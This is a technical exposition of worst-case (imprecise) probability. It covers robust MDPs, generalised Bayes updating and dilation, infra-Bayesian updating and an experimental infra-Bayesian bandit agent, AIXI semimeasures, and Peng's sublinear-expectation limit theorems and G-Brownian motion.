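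In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) treat turn-based games as a special case of robust models with polytopes. For a fixed discount factor, they construct one linear program whose solutions give the optimal value and all optimal stationary policies. They also give strongly polynomial algorithms for several kinds of credal set, including intervals. The number of arithmetic operations these algorithms need depends on the size of the model but not on how many digits its probabilities have.

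Zhong and Ye show that if the discount factor is part of the input, a similarly compact linear program would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. When the uncertainty is independent only across states, the optimal value and policy can be irrational, as in the pump game, so a linear program with rational coefficients cannot give them directly.

### Fixing the controller

All of this difficulty comes from searching for the controller's best choice. Suppose the controller takes action $a$ with a fixed probability $\pi(a)$, and the uncertainty is independent across actions. The worst-case expected harm after one step is then

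$$F_\pi(f)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\overline{E}_a(f),$$

which is the upper expectation of a mixture of credal sets and therefore sublinear. If the uncertainty links the actions, $F_\pi$ is the maximum of $\sum_a\pi(a)\,p_a\cdot f$ over a convex set of linked distributions, so it is still sublinear.

In the plant example, fixing mode B gives $\max(f_3,f_4)$. The bounds on fires and leaks are now 0 and 1, and their sum is a valid bound on the total. Any bound for a fixed policy also bounds the best value $F$, because the controller could always follow that policy.

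Verifying a given controller is therefore easier than finding one. Even if the discount factor is part of the input, Suilen and Pérez's linear program evaluates a fixed policy in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method for finding the best policy is known. In the repeated pump game, suppose someone proposes running pump 1 with probability 0.6 every day and claims that the expected discounted harm is at most 0.6. Two inequalities prove the claim, one for each place the adversary can put the fault:

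$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0=0.6\le 0.6,$$
$$0.6\times\tfrac12\times 0.6+0.4\times 1=0.58\le 0.6.$$

They also cover an adversary who randomises or changes the fault's location from day to day, and the check never needs the irrational optimum.

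## How is a worst-case expectation updated on evidence?

When evidence shows that an event $B$ has occurred, Bayes' rule replaces a distribution $p$ with the conditional distribution $p(\cdot\mid B)$. This gives each state $x$ in $B$ the probability $p(x)/p(B)$ and every other state zero. The generalised Bayes rule does this to every distribution in the credal set, so the updated upper expectation is

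$$\overline{E}(f\mid B)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}}\frac{E_p[1_B f]}{p(B)},$$

where $1_B$ is 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere. If the lower probability of $B$ is positive, we can find this value without the set. It is the only number $v$ with

$$\overline{E}\big(1_B(f-v)\big)=0.$$

This follows from the identity $E_p[1_B(f-v)]=p(B)\,(E_p[f\mid B]-v)$, which holds for each $p$. The maximum over $p$ is zero exactly when $v$ is the largest conditional expectation. This maximum strictly decreases as $v$ rises, because $p(B)$ is always at least the lower probability of $B$, so the solution is unique.

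The function $1_B(f-v)$ describes a purchase of $f$ at price $v$ that is cancelled if $B$ does not occur. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, gives the mirror-image equation for lower previsions as the condition that makes prices before and after the evidence jointly coherent.

In the three-outcome example, suppose we learn that an accident has happened but not which kind. The probability $m$ of a minor accident lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability $s$ of a severe one lies between 0.01 and 0.05. For $v$ between 1 and 10, the upper expectation of $1_B(h-v)$ is $0.1(1-v)+0.05(10-v)=0.6-0.15v$. This is zero at $v=4$, so the worst-case expected harm given an accident is 4. The worst distribution had $m=0.3$ before we learned of the accident but has $m=0.1$ now, because frequent minor accidents would make it less likely that this one is severe.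 Conditioning only the original worst distribution would give $0.8/0.35$, or about 2.29, which is too low.

### When the event may have had probability zero

Suppose instead that the credal set is the line from "accidents never happen" to the distribution with $m=0.3$ and $s=0.1$. Every distribution except the first makes a quarter of accidents severe, so the expected harm given an accident is 3.25. But the equation no longer picks out this number. Now

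$$\overline{E}\big(1_B(h-v)\big)=\max\{0,\ 1.3-0.4v\},$$

which is zero for every $v$ from 3.25 upwards.

Coherence allows any value from 3.25 to 10 here. Natural extension takes the most cautious value, 10, which is the greatest harm in $B$. Regular extension takes the smallest $v$ for which $\overline{E}(1_B(h-v))\le 0$, so it can still be computed from the functional alone. This amounts to conditioning every distribution that gives $B$ positive probability. De Cooman and Zaffalon point out that natural extension would make some successful models useless, including Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model for learning from counts.

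However, regular extension can be very sensitive to small changes in the set. Adding a distribution in which a severe accident has probability $10^{-9}$ and a minor one never happens leaves the worst-case expected harm before the evidence at 1.3, but raises the value given an accident from 3.25 to 10. If every distribution gives $B$ probability zero, both methods return the greatest harm in $B$.

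### Dilation

Let $X$ be a fair coin and $Y$ an independent coin that lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both and tells us only whether they differ. They differ with probability 1/2 whatever $\theta$ is, so the generalised Bayes rule applies without difficulty. If they differ, $X$ is heads exactly when $Y$ is tails, and

$$P(X=\text{heads}\mid\text{differ})=\frac{\tfrac12(1-\theta)}{\tfrac12}=1-\theta.$$

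If they match, the probability of heads is $\theta$. This probability was exactly 1/2 before the report, and after either report it can be any value in $[0,1]$.

The functional gives the same result. Since $\theta$ can take any value, the upper expectation of a function is the larger of two averages over $X$, one with $Y$ fixed at heads and the other with $Y$ fixed at tails. For the event that $X$ is heads, the equation becomes $\max\{\tfrac12(1-v),-\tfrac12v\}=0$, so $v=1$.

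This effect is called dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) defines an experiment as strictly dilating an event if every possible result widens the event's probability interval at both ends. A single distribution cannot produce dilation, because if one result raises the probability of an event, some other result must lower it. Each $\theta$ in the coin example obeys that rule, since $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ average to 1/2. But the upper probability of 1 comes from $\theta=1$ when the coins match and from $\theta=0$ when they differ, and $\theta$ cannot have both values.

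Dilation also complicates an argument for credal sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that a fair coin should have the probability $\{0.5\}$ and a coin of unknown bias the interval $[0,1]$, because there is much more evidence about the first. In the coin example of dilation, though, the interval widens when evidence arrives.

The widening can still be reasonable. de Cooman and Zaffalon consider a disease that 1 per cent of patients have and a test that is always correct, and ask how probable it is that a patient whose result is missing is healthy. If results go missing equally often for sick and healthy patients, the probability stays at 0.99. If nothing is known about why results go missing, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, since perhaps only sick patients' results get lost. Knowing more about the cause narrows the interval. For example, if sick patients'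 results go missing at most ten times as often as healthy patients' results, the probability of health is at least $0.99/(0.99+0.1)$, or about 0.91.

### Abandoning the best plan

Dilation becomes a practical problem when someone acts on the worst case. Suppose an operator can either run a machine, which causes harm 1 if $X$ is tails and 0 if it is heads, or stop it, which causes harm 0.6 regardless of $X$. Before deciding, the operator will learn whether the coins differ.

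| Plan | Worst-case expected harm beforehand |
|---|---|
| Run whatever the report | 0.5 |
| Stop whatever the report | 0.6 |
| Run after one report, stop after the other | 0.8 |

The best plan is to run regardless of the report. But after either report, the worst-case expected harm of running is 1, so an operator who updates will stop and incur a harm of 0.6. An operator who foresees this would accept extra harm of up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the report.

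Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain this inconsistency as a switch between two games against an adversary who picks the distribution. In the first game, the adversary picks it before the observation, and the best response may be to ignore the observation. In the second, the adversary picks it afterwards, and the best response is to condition on the observation. Someone who uses the worst-case expectation plans for the first game but, after the observation, acts as if playing the second. The two games agree if the set is rectangular and every observation is possible.

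We can make the operator's set rectangular by letting the probability of heads after "match" and after "differ" vary independently. Stopping is then best both before and after the report. But the enlarged set allows any probability of heads even before the report, so the operator becomes consistent by discarding the knowledge that the coin is fair.

### Other rules for updating

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid dilation, changing the updating rule or restricting which credal sets are reasonable. One sufficient restriction is to require the event to be independent of the observation under every distribution in the set. In the coin example, the two are independent only when $\theta=1/2$.

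Gong and Meng compare the generalised Bayes rule with two alternatives. Dempster's rule sets the upper probability of $A$ given $B$ to $\overline{P}(A\cap B)/\overline{P}(B)$, and the Geometric rule sets the lower probability to $\underline{P}(A\cap B)/\underline{P}(B)$. They test all three rules on a well-known puzzle in which one of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be spared. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard says "B". If A is to be spared, the guard could name either B or C, and names B with an unknown probability $\delta$. Given the guard's answer, the probability that A lives is $\delta/(1+\delta)$.

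| Rule | Probability that A lives, after either answer |
|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1/3 |
| Generalised Bayes | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 0 |

Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule avoid dilation here, but they cause a sure loss. With Dempster's rule, A would sell a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if A lives, then buy it back for 0.45 after the guard speaks, losing 0.05 whatever the guard says. Using the rule amounts to assuming that the guard was certain to give the answer he gave, and that cannot be true of both answers.

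Narrowing the interval after every result is also suspicious. Gong and Meng object that if every result would rule out certain probabilities, one could have ruled them out before looking. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) calls this narrowing *constriction* and gives dilation as one motive for studying rules that can produce it. The generalised Bayes rule cannot produce constriction in several standard cases. It has the opposite weakness, because it leaves an event's prior interval of $[0,1]$ unchanged, however strong the data.

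*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes keeping the first-order set and adding confidences in claims about it. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but the highest level yields first-order confidences that are effectively free of it.

### Remembering the branch that did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, changes what gets updated. They wanted a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to include the true world. Their functions are payoffs between 0 and 1, so the worst case is the minimum expected payoff.

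In place of a distribution they use a pair $(\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a measure of any total mass and $b$ is a constant. The value of a payoff function $f$ under the pair is $\mu\cdot f+b$, and its value under a set of pairs is the smallest such number, which we write $\underline{E}(f)$. To update on $B$, one must also specify a function $g$ that gives the payoff the agent would have received outside $B$. Each pair then becomes

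$$\big(1_B\,\mu,\ \ b+\mu\cdot(1_{B^c}\,g)\big),$$

where $B^c$ is the complement of $B$. The measure loses its mass outside $B$, and the constant keeps the value that this mass would have earned. The value of $f$ under the new pair is $\mu\cdot(1_Bf+1_{B^c}g)+b$, which is the old pair's value for "$f$ on $B$ and $g$ elsewhere". Taking the minimum over all pairs shows that the update preserves the ranking of any two plans that agree outside $B$.

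For the operator, let payoff be 1 minus harm. Running pays 1 if $X$ is heads and 0 otherwise, and stopping pays 0.4. The report is "differ", and the plan was to run after "match" too. The two extreme distributions, in which $Y$ always lands heads or always tails, become these pairs:

| $Y$ always lands | Mass left | Constant | Value of running | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2, with $X$ tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
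| Tails | 1/2, with $X$ heads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

These are the same values the plans had beforehand, so the operator keeps running. Without the constants, running would be worth 0 and stopping 0.2, so the operator would abandon the plan and stop, as before.

The guarantee covers only plans with the same $g$. If stopping had utility 0.9, the best plan would be to always stop. But an operator who assumes they would have run after "match" would still prefer running after "differ", by 0.5 to 0.45. The update keeps the operator on the assumed plan even if it is a bad one, so the operator must compare whole plans before updating.

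To turn the result back into a normalised functional, Kosoy and Appel subtract the value of the zero function and rescale:

$$\underline{E}(f\mid B,g)=\frac{\underline{E}(1_Bf+1_{B^c}g)-\underline{E}(1_{B^c}g)}{\underline{E}(1_B+1_{B^c}g)-\underline{E}(1_{B^c}g)}.$$

If we start from a credal set and $f$ is the indicator of an event, setting $g=0$, the worst possible value on the other branch, gives the Geometric rule, and setting $g=1$, the best possible value, gives Dempster's rule. The generalised Bayes rule uses the answer itself as the value on the other branch, because its lower expectation $v$ solves $\underline{E}(1_Bf+1_{B^c}v)=v$. The denominator is zero when nothing that happens in $B$ can affect the worst case. With $g=0$, this means that $B$ has lower probability zero, so the earlier difficulty partly remains.

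### The duality for infradistributions

The constant $b$ breaks positive homogeneity, since doubling $f$ does not double $\mu\cdot f+b$. The functional is therefore concave instead of superlinear. Kosoy and Appel prove a correspondence for continuous payoff functions on a compact metric space. On one side are functionals $\underline{E}$ that are concave, monotone and uniformly continuous, with $\underline{E}(0)=0$ and $\underline{E}(1)=1$. On the other are sets of pairs, called infradistributions, with these properties:

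- The set is non-empty, closed and convex.
- Adding to a member any pair that gives every payoff function a nonnegative value produces another member. Such pairs may contain negative mass.
- The minimal members, which cannot be produced from other members in this way, have no negative mass.
- The smallest value over the set is 0 for the constant payoff 0 and 1 for the constant payoff 1, and it varies uniformly continuously with the payoff function.

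The functional $\underline{E}(f)$ is the minimum of $\mu\cdot f+b$ over the pairs $(\mu,b)$ in the set, and the set consists of every pair with $\mu\cdot f+b\ge\underline{E}(f)$ for all $f$. Each determines the other for the same geometric reason as with credal sets, except that a plane touching the functional's graph now determines both the measure $\mu$ and the constant $b$, which is the plane's height at $f=0$. A credal set is the special case in which every minimal pair has a measure of mass 1 and a constant of 0.

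Since $1_Bf+1_{B^c}g$ must be continuous, the update applies directly only to events that are both open and closed, such as a finite record of past observations. For other evidence, Kosoy and Appel replace $1_B$ with a continuous function that gives the likelihood of the evidence in each state.

### Ultracontributions and semimeasures

The constants are unnecessary if every branch that did not happen counts as harmless. Later infra-Bayesian work handles this case with sets of subdistributions. An ultracontribution, in its homogeneous form, is a non-empty closed convex set of subdistributions that contains every subdistribution smaller than one of its members. Its functional $F$ gives the largest expected harm over the set. On a finite state space with no information order, these are the sets in the lower powerdomain of domain theory, so their functionals are exactly the monotone, sublinear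 functionals on nonnegative functions with $F(1)\le 1$.

Updating on $B$ deletes the mass outside $B$, so the new functional is $F(1_Bf)$. This is defined even if $B$ has probability zero. In the accident example, the value stays at 0.8 after learning that an accident has happened. This value is the harm weighted by the probability of an accident, so it is suitable for comparing plans. It is not the expected harm given an accident, which can be as high as 4.

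Missing mass also appears in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI predicts with a weighted mixture of computable hypotheses, some of which stop producing predictions after a finite time. The mixture is therefore only a semimeasure $\nu$. The probability of a finite sequence $x$ can exceed the total probability of its one-step extensions:

$$\nu(x)\ \ge\ \sum_a\nu(xa).$$

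The shortfall is commonly interpreted as the probability that the agent dies. One can instead interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. In that case, one replaces $\nu$ with the credal set of all distributions on infinite sequences that give each finite beginning at least the probability $\nu$ gives it. The worst-case expectation then assigns the shortfall to the continuation with the lowest payoff.

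For example, let $\nu$ give probability 0.6 to a good next observation and 0.3 to a bad one, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Suppose death has payoff 0. If the good observation has payoff 1 and the bad one has payoff 0, the death interpretation and the credal set both give a value of 0.6. If the bad observation has payoff −1 instead, the death interpretation gives $0.6-0.3=0.3$, but the credal set gives $0.6-0.3-0.1=0.2$, because its worst case assigns the missing 0.1 to the bad observation. With nonnegative discounted rewards, the credal set recovers AIXI's usual recursive value. It also allows more general payoffs, for which the best agent maximises its lower expectation.

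### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a workshop paper by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), presents the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent stores only the extreme minimal pairs of each set, and it can mix sets using ordinary prior weights or take the worst case over them. It works on problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. With a single pair, it exactly matched a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of reward.

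In a second bandit, an unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of reward every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy, is lower than that of Bayesian agents who are certain that each arm's chance is at a particular end of its range. Those agents are a weak baseline, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

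Another test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, which contains 1 dollar. The agent takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, which is optimal. But the agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against.

The most informative experiment is a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has no prior over whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents have one that is either right or badly wrong. The table gives results for the greedy agents, which always pick the arm that currently looks best.

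| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior, barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. The agent's median regret with this method was 595.2.

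The infra-Bayesian agent therefore does no better than a Bayesian agent with a correct prior, but much better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in those worlds, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent learns which arm gives more reward but then avoids it because of the possible trap.

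The regrets also imply a catastrophe probability of 0.01 per pull, so the better-paying arm is worth $0.7-10\alpha$ to an agent that gives the risky world probability $\alpha$. Once a greedy Bayesian agent knows which arm is which, it prefers the safer arm whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.04. A prior of 50 per cent would have made it cautious too, but Aryal and colleagues report results only for priors of 1 and 99 per cent.

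None of the baselines uses a credal set with the generalised Bayes rule, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the constants and how much from worst-case reasoning in general. The code handles only small sets of hypotheses, and regret still grows linearly with time. The agent has not yet been extended to decisions with several steps, where a plan can be abandoned halfway.

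## What do worst-case expectations say about averages and continuous time?

Two theorems of ordinary probability theory describe long series of repetitions. The average result tends to the expected value (the law of large numbers), and the total deviation from the expected value, divided by the square root of the number of repetitions, tends to a normal distribution (the central limit theorem). In their basic form, both theorems assume that the repetitions are independent and have the same distribution. Peng proved versions of both for upper expectations and used them to build a theory of random motion in continuous time.

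Peng starts from the functional instead of a set of distributions. A sublinear expectation space consists of a state space, a linear space of functions on it (the random variables), and a functional $\overline{E}$ on those functions that satisfies his four axioms. The definition doesn't use probabilities. One reason for this choice is that upper probabilities lose information. Another is that people can estimate a mean without first estimating probabilities. Given a sample $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of $X$, they can estimate the mean of $\varphi(X)$ by averaging the $\varphi(x_i)$. The choice also simplifies the proofs, because the limit theorems don't need countable additivity.

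### Independence that depends on order

The distribution of a random variable $X$ is the functional that takes each test function $\varphi$ to $\overline{E}(\varphi(X))$. Two random variables are identically distributed if these functionals agree. The same set of distributions is then possible for both, but their true distributions may differ. If all we know about two machines is that each has an accident probability between 0.01 and 0.05, their accident counts for one run are identically distributed in Peng's sense, even if one machine is five times as likely to have an accident as the other.

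$Y$ is independent from $X$ if, for every test function $\varphi$,

$$\overline{E}\big(\varphi(X,Y)\big)=\overline{E}\Big(\overline{E}\big(\varphi(x,Y)\big)\big|_{x=X}\Big).$$

We compute the right-hand side by fixing a value $x$, taking the worst case over $Y$, and then taking the worst case over $X$. Observing $X$ therefore leaves the set of possible distributions of $Y$ unchanged. For a single distribution, this is ordinary independence.

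With more than one distribution, the order matters. Suppose $X$ is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with probability 1/2 each, where nature picks the size $\sigma$ between 1 and 2, and $Y$ is identically distributed. Consider the upper expectation of $XY^2$:

- If $Y$ is independent from $X$, nature sees $X$ before picking the size of $Y$. It makes $Y^2=4$ when $X$ is positive and $Y^2=1$ when $X$ is negative. With $X=\pm2$, the expectation is $\tfrac12\times 8-\tfrac12\times 2=3$.
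- If $X$ is independent from $Y$, nature sees $Y$ before picking the size of $X$. The mean of $X$ is zero whatever the size, so the expectation is 0.

Because of this asymmetry, one might object that Peng's relation isn't really independence. Guo and Li (2023), in *Functional central limit theorem with mean-uncertainty under sublinear expectation*, show what the relation means for ordinary distributions. They start with a credal set for a single result. Each result in the sequence can have any distribution in this set, and the choice can depend on the earlier results. A rule that assigns a distribution to the next result for each possible history is a probability kernel, and a sequence of kernels determines one joint distribution of all the results. Under the upper expectation over all these joint distributions, each result is independent from the earlier ones in Peng's sense.

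The construction answers the objection by treating the order as an order in time, with $Y$ coming after $X$. "Independent" here describes the set of joint distributions, not each distribution in it. Under most of them, the results are dependent in the ordinary sense, because the distribution of a later result can depend on earlier results. The set is rectangular, like the sets for which the robust Bellman equation is exact.

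### The law of large numbers

Let $X_1,X_2,\dots$ be identically distributed, with each one independent from those before it. Write $\overline\mu=\overline{E}(X_1)$ and $\underline\mu=-\overline{E}(-X_1)$ for the largest and smallest possible means, and $S_n$ for the sum of the first $n$. Peng's law of large numbers is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\overline{E}\big(\varphi(S_n/n)\big)=\max_{\underline\mu\le v\le\overline\mu}\varphi(v)$$

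for every continuous $\varphi$ that grows at most linearly. In the limit, the average can be any number in the interval, and the theorem gives no probabilities within it. Peng calls this a maximal distribution.

Suppose the operation in the accident example runs every day, and the accident probabilities can take any values within their limits each day. The mean harm per run is then between 0.2 and 0.8. As the number of days grows, the worst-case expected amount by which the average harm exceeds 0.8 tends to 0, but the worst-case expected distance between the average and 0.5 tends to 0.3. So repetition removes the effect of chance but doesn't narrow the range of possible means.

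Guo and Li's construction allows a short proof when variances are bounded. Under any of the joint distributions, subtract from each result its expected value given the earlier results. These conditional means all lie in the interval, so their average does too. The remainders have conditional mean zero, so they are uncorrelated. If no member of the credal set has a variance above $V$, the sum of $n$ remainders has variance at most $nV$, and the expected distance of $S_n/n$ from the average of the conditional means is at most $\sqrt{V/n}$. For a $\varphi$ that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the upper expectation is therefore at most $\max\varphi+\sqrt{V/n}$. It is also at least $\max\varphi-\sqrt{V/n}$, because one of the joint distributions always draws the next result from a member of the credal set whose mean maximizes $\varphi$.

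In the accident example, the largest variance is 4.74, at $m=0.1$ and $s=0.05$. After 10,000 runs, the amount by which the average exceeds 0.8 therefore has a worst-case expectation of at most 0.022.

If variances may be infinite, the convergence can be slower. Song (2022), in *A Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations*, quotes an error bound of order $n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$ when $|X_1|^{1+\beta}$ has a finite upper expectation. For $\beta=1$ this is the rate $n^{-1/2}$ from the proof above. Reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many repetitions when $\beta=1$ and 1,000 times as many when $\beta=1/2$.

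Song also studies how the average behaves along a single infinite series. Under every distribution in the set, all the limit points of the average lie between $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$ with probability 1. If the set is weakly compact and the results satisfy mild conditions, then for every $\mu$ in the interval, some distribution in the set makes the average converge to $\mu$. The limit can also depend on the first few results. For example, under some distribution in the set, the average harm tends to 0.8 if the first run is safe and to 0.2 if it is not.

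Compactness matters here. Suppose the accident probabilities may vary for any finite number of runs, but the mean harm must then stay at 0.5. Every function of finitely many runs has the same upper expectation as before, since the probabilities can keep varying until those runs are over. But the average now tends to 0.5 under every distribution in the set.

### The central limit theorem

For the central limit theorem, Peng assumes that the mean is known to be zero and only the variance is uncertain. Let $\overline\sigma^2=\overline{E}(X_1^2)$ and $\underline\sigma^2=-\overline{E}(-X_1^2)$. Then

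$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\overline{E}\big(\varphi(S_n/\sqrt n)\big)=\overline{E}\big(\varphi(X)\big),$$

where $X$ has the G-normal distribution. To find the right-hand side, solve the G-heat equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\frac12\left[\overline\sigma^2\Big(\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2}\Big)^{+}-\underline\sigma^2\Big(\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2}\Big)^{-}\right],\qquad u(0,x)=\varphi(x),$$

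where $a^+=\max(a,0)$ and $a^-=\max(-a,0)$. The value is $u(1,0)$. The name comes from the function $G(a)=\frac12(\overline\sigma^2a^+-\underline\sigma^2a^-)$, which is the largest value of $\frac12\sigma^2a$ over the permitted variances.

One can read $u(t,x)$ as the worst-case expected value of $\varphi$ at the end of a random walk that is now at $x$ and has time $t$ left. In a short time $\delta$ the walk moves by $\sqrt\delta X$. A Taylor expansion gives

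$$u(t+\delta,x)=\overline{E}\big(u(t,x+\sqrt\delta X)\big)\approx u+\overline{E}\Big(\sqrt\delta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}X+\frac{\delta}{2}\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2}X^2\Big).$$

The term in $X$ contributes nothing because $X$ has mean zero under every distribution, and the upper expectation of the last term is $\delta\,G(\partial^2u/\partial x^2)$. The worst-case variance is therefore the largest one where $u$ is convex in $x$ and the smallest one where $u$ is concave. The G-heat equation is the continuous counterpart of the robust Bellman equation.

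Peng's proof applies this recursion to the actual sum. It evaluates the solution of the equation after each of the $n$ steps and splits each change into a main part and an error. The main parts have upper expectation zero because of the equation. A theorem of Nicolai Krylov on the smoothness of solutions shows that the error in one step is at most of order $n^{-1-\alpha/2}$ for some $\alpha>0$, so the total error is at most of order $n^{-\alpha/2}$ and vanishes. The solution may not be smooth at the final time, so Peng stops slightly early, and if $\underline\sigma=0$ he adds a little normal noise and removes it afterwards. Since only $G$ enters the argument, the $X_i$ don't have to be identically distributed. They only need mean zero, the same $\overline\sigma$ and $\underline\sigma$, and a common bound on some moment of order above two.

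If $\varphi$ is convex, $u$ stays convex at all times, so the worst case always has the largest variance. The G-normal value is then the ordinary normal expectation with standard deviation $\overline\sigma$. If $\varphi$ is concave, the standard deviation is $\underline\sigma$ instead. For example, with standard deviations between 1 and 2, the upper expectation of $X^4$ is $3\times 2^4=48$ and the lower expectation is $3\times 1^4=3$.

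### Constant volatility is not the worst case

The G-normal distribution is not just the set of normal distributions with standard deviations between $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$, although these two cases suggest that it is. Let $\varphi$ be 1 for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is 1/2 under every normal distribution with mean zero, and therefore under every mixture of them.

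To find the G-normal upper probability, look for a solution that is convex below 0 and concave above it. Nature then uses $\overline\sigma$ below 0 and $\underline\sigma$ above. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $p$ is the unknown value at $x=0$, the solutions of the two ordinary heat equations are

$$u(t,x)=\begin{cases}2p\,\Phi\big(x/(\overline\sigma\sqrt t)\big) & x\le 0,\\[2pt] 1-2(1-p)\,\Phi\big(-x/(\underline\sigma\sqrt t)\big) & x\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

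Both equal $p$ at $x=0$. Their slopes there must also agree, which requires $p/\overline\sigma=(1-p)/\underline\sigma$, so

$$p=\frac{\overline\sigma}{\overline\sigma+\underline\sigma}.$$

The resulting $u$ has the convex and concave parts we assumed, so it solves the G-heat equation. The jump in $\varphi$ causes no difficulty, because continuous ramps just above and just below 0 give values arbitrarily close to $p$. With standard deviations between 1 and 2, the upper probability is 2/3.

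The extra probability comes from letting volatility, the size of the random steps, depend on the current position. Large steps below zero give the walk a better chance of crossing, and small steps above zero make it less likely to fall back. Two steps are enough to show this. Suppose each has a size between 1 and 2 and is equally likely to go up or down, and let the first have size 1.5. If it goes up, a second step of size 1 keeps the walk above zero. If it goes down, a second step of size 2 brings the walk above zero half the time. The walk ends above zero with probability 3/4, whereas the probability would be at most 1/2 if both sizes had to be fixed in advance. As the number of steps grows, the worst-case probability tends to 2/3.

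Peng also distinguishes the two using $X^3$, which has positive upper expectation under the G-normal distribution whenever $\underline\sigma<\overline\sigma$, but expectation zero under every normal distribution with mean zero. We can see why by expanding $(X+Y)^3$. If $Y$ is independent from $X$, the upper expectation of $XY^2$ is 3, as we found earlier, so the term $3XY^2$ has upper expectation 9, and the other terms contribute nothing.

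A bound computed by trying every constant parameter can therefore be too low. Suppose a system fails if such a walk ends above zero, and the failure probability must be at most 0.6. Simulations with any constant volatility between 1 and 2 would give about 0.5, so the system would pass. But a volatility that varies with the position can raise the probability to 2/3. If the range were 1 to 9, the worst case would be 0.9. Trying the largest constant volatility is enough when the harm function is convex, but harm that jumps at a threshold is neither convex nor concave. Peng remarks that traders can often get correct values from normal distributions with carefully chosen parameters, but warns that this is risky if they don't understand why it works.

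### G-Brownian motion

Ordinary Brownian motion is the continuous limit of a random walk with a fixed variance per unit of time. Hu and Peng define G-Brownian motion as a process $B_t$ that starts at 0 and whose increments $B_{t+s}-B_t$ are independent from the path up to time $t$ and distributed like $\sqrt s\,X$, where $X$ is G-normal. The G-expectation is the upper expectation for functions of its path. For a function of $B_1$ and $B_2$, solving the G-heat equation back from time 2 to time 1 with the value of $B_1$ fixed gives a function of $B_1$. Solving the equation again from time 1 to time 0, starting from that function, gives the G-expectation. Functions of the path at more times need one solution per interval, and limits extend the definition to functions of the whole path.

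The quadratic variation of a path is the limit of the sum of its squared increments as the intervals shrink. For ordinary Brownian motion with variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\sigma^2t$ at time $t$. For G-Brownian motion, the law of large numbers applied to the squared increments shows that the quadratic variation can be anything between $\underline\sigma^2t$ and $\overline\sigma^2t$. Peng points out that the quadratic variation is itself a process with independent and identically distributed increments, so it has its own uncertainty.

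Denis and colleagues prove that the G-expectation is the upper expectation of a weakly compact set of ordinary probability distributions on continuous paths. In their model, nature controls the volatility $\sigma_s$ of an ordinary Brownian motion $W$ between $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$, using only what has happened so far, and the path is

$$B_t=\int_0^t\sigma_s\,dW_s.$$

The proof treats volatility as a control. Let $v(t,x)$ be the largest expected value of $\varphi(x+B_t)$ over all volatility strategies. Following one strategy for a short time and then the best one from the new position gives the recursion that led to the G-heat equation. The equation has only one solution with the given starting values, so $v$ is the G-expectation. Repeating the argument between observation times extends the result to functions of the path at finitely many times.

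It remains to show compactness. Under every strategy, the fourth moment of $B_t-B_s$ is at most $3\overline\sigma^4(t-s)^2$. By Kolmogorov's criterion, this bound limits how sharply the paths can vary, uniformly over strategies, so the set of distributions is tight. Its closure is therefore weakly compact, and taking the closure doesn't change the upper expectation of any bounded continuous function.

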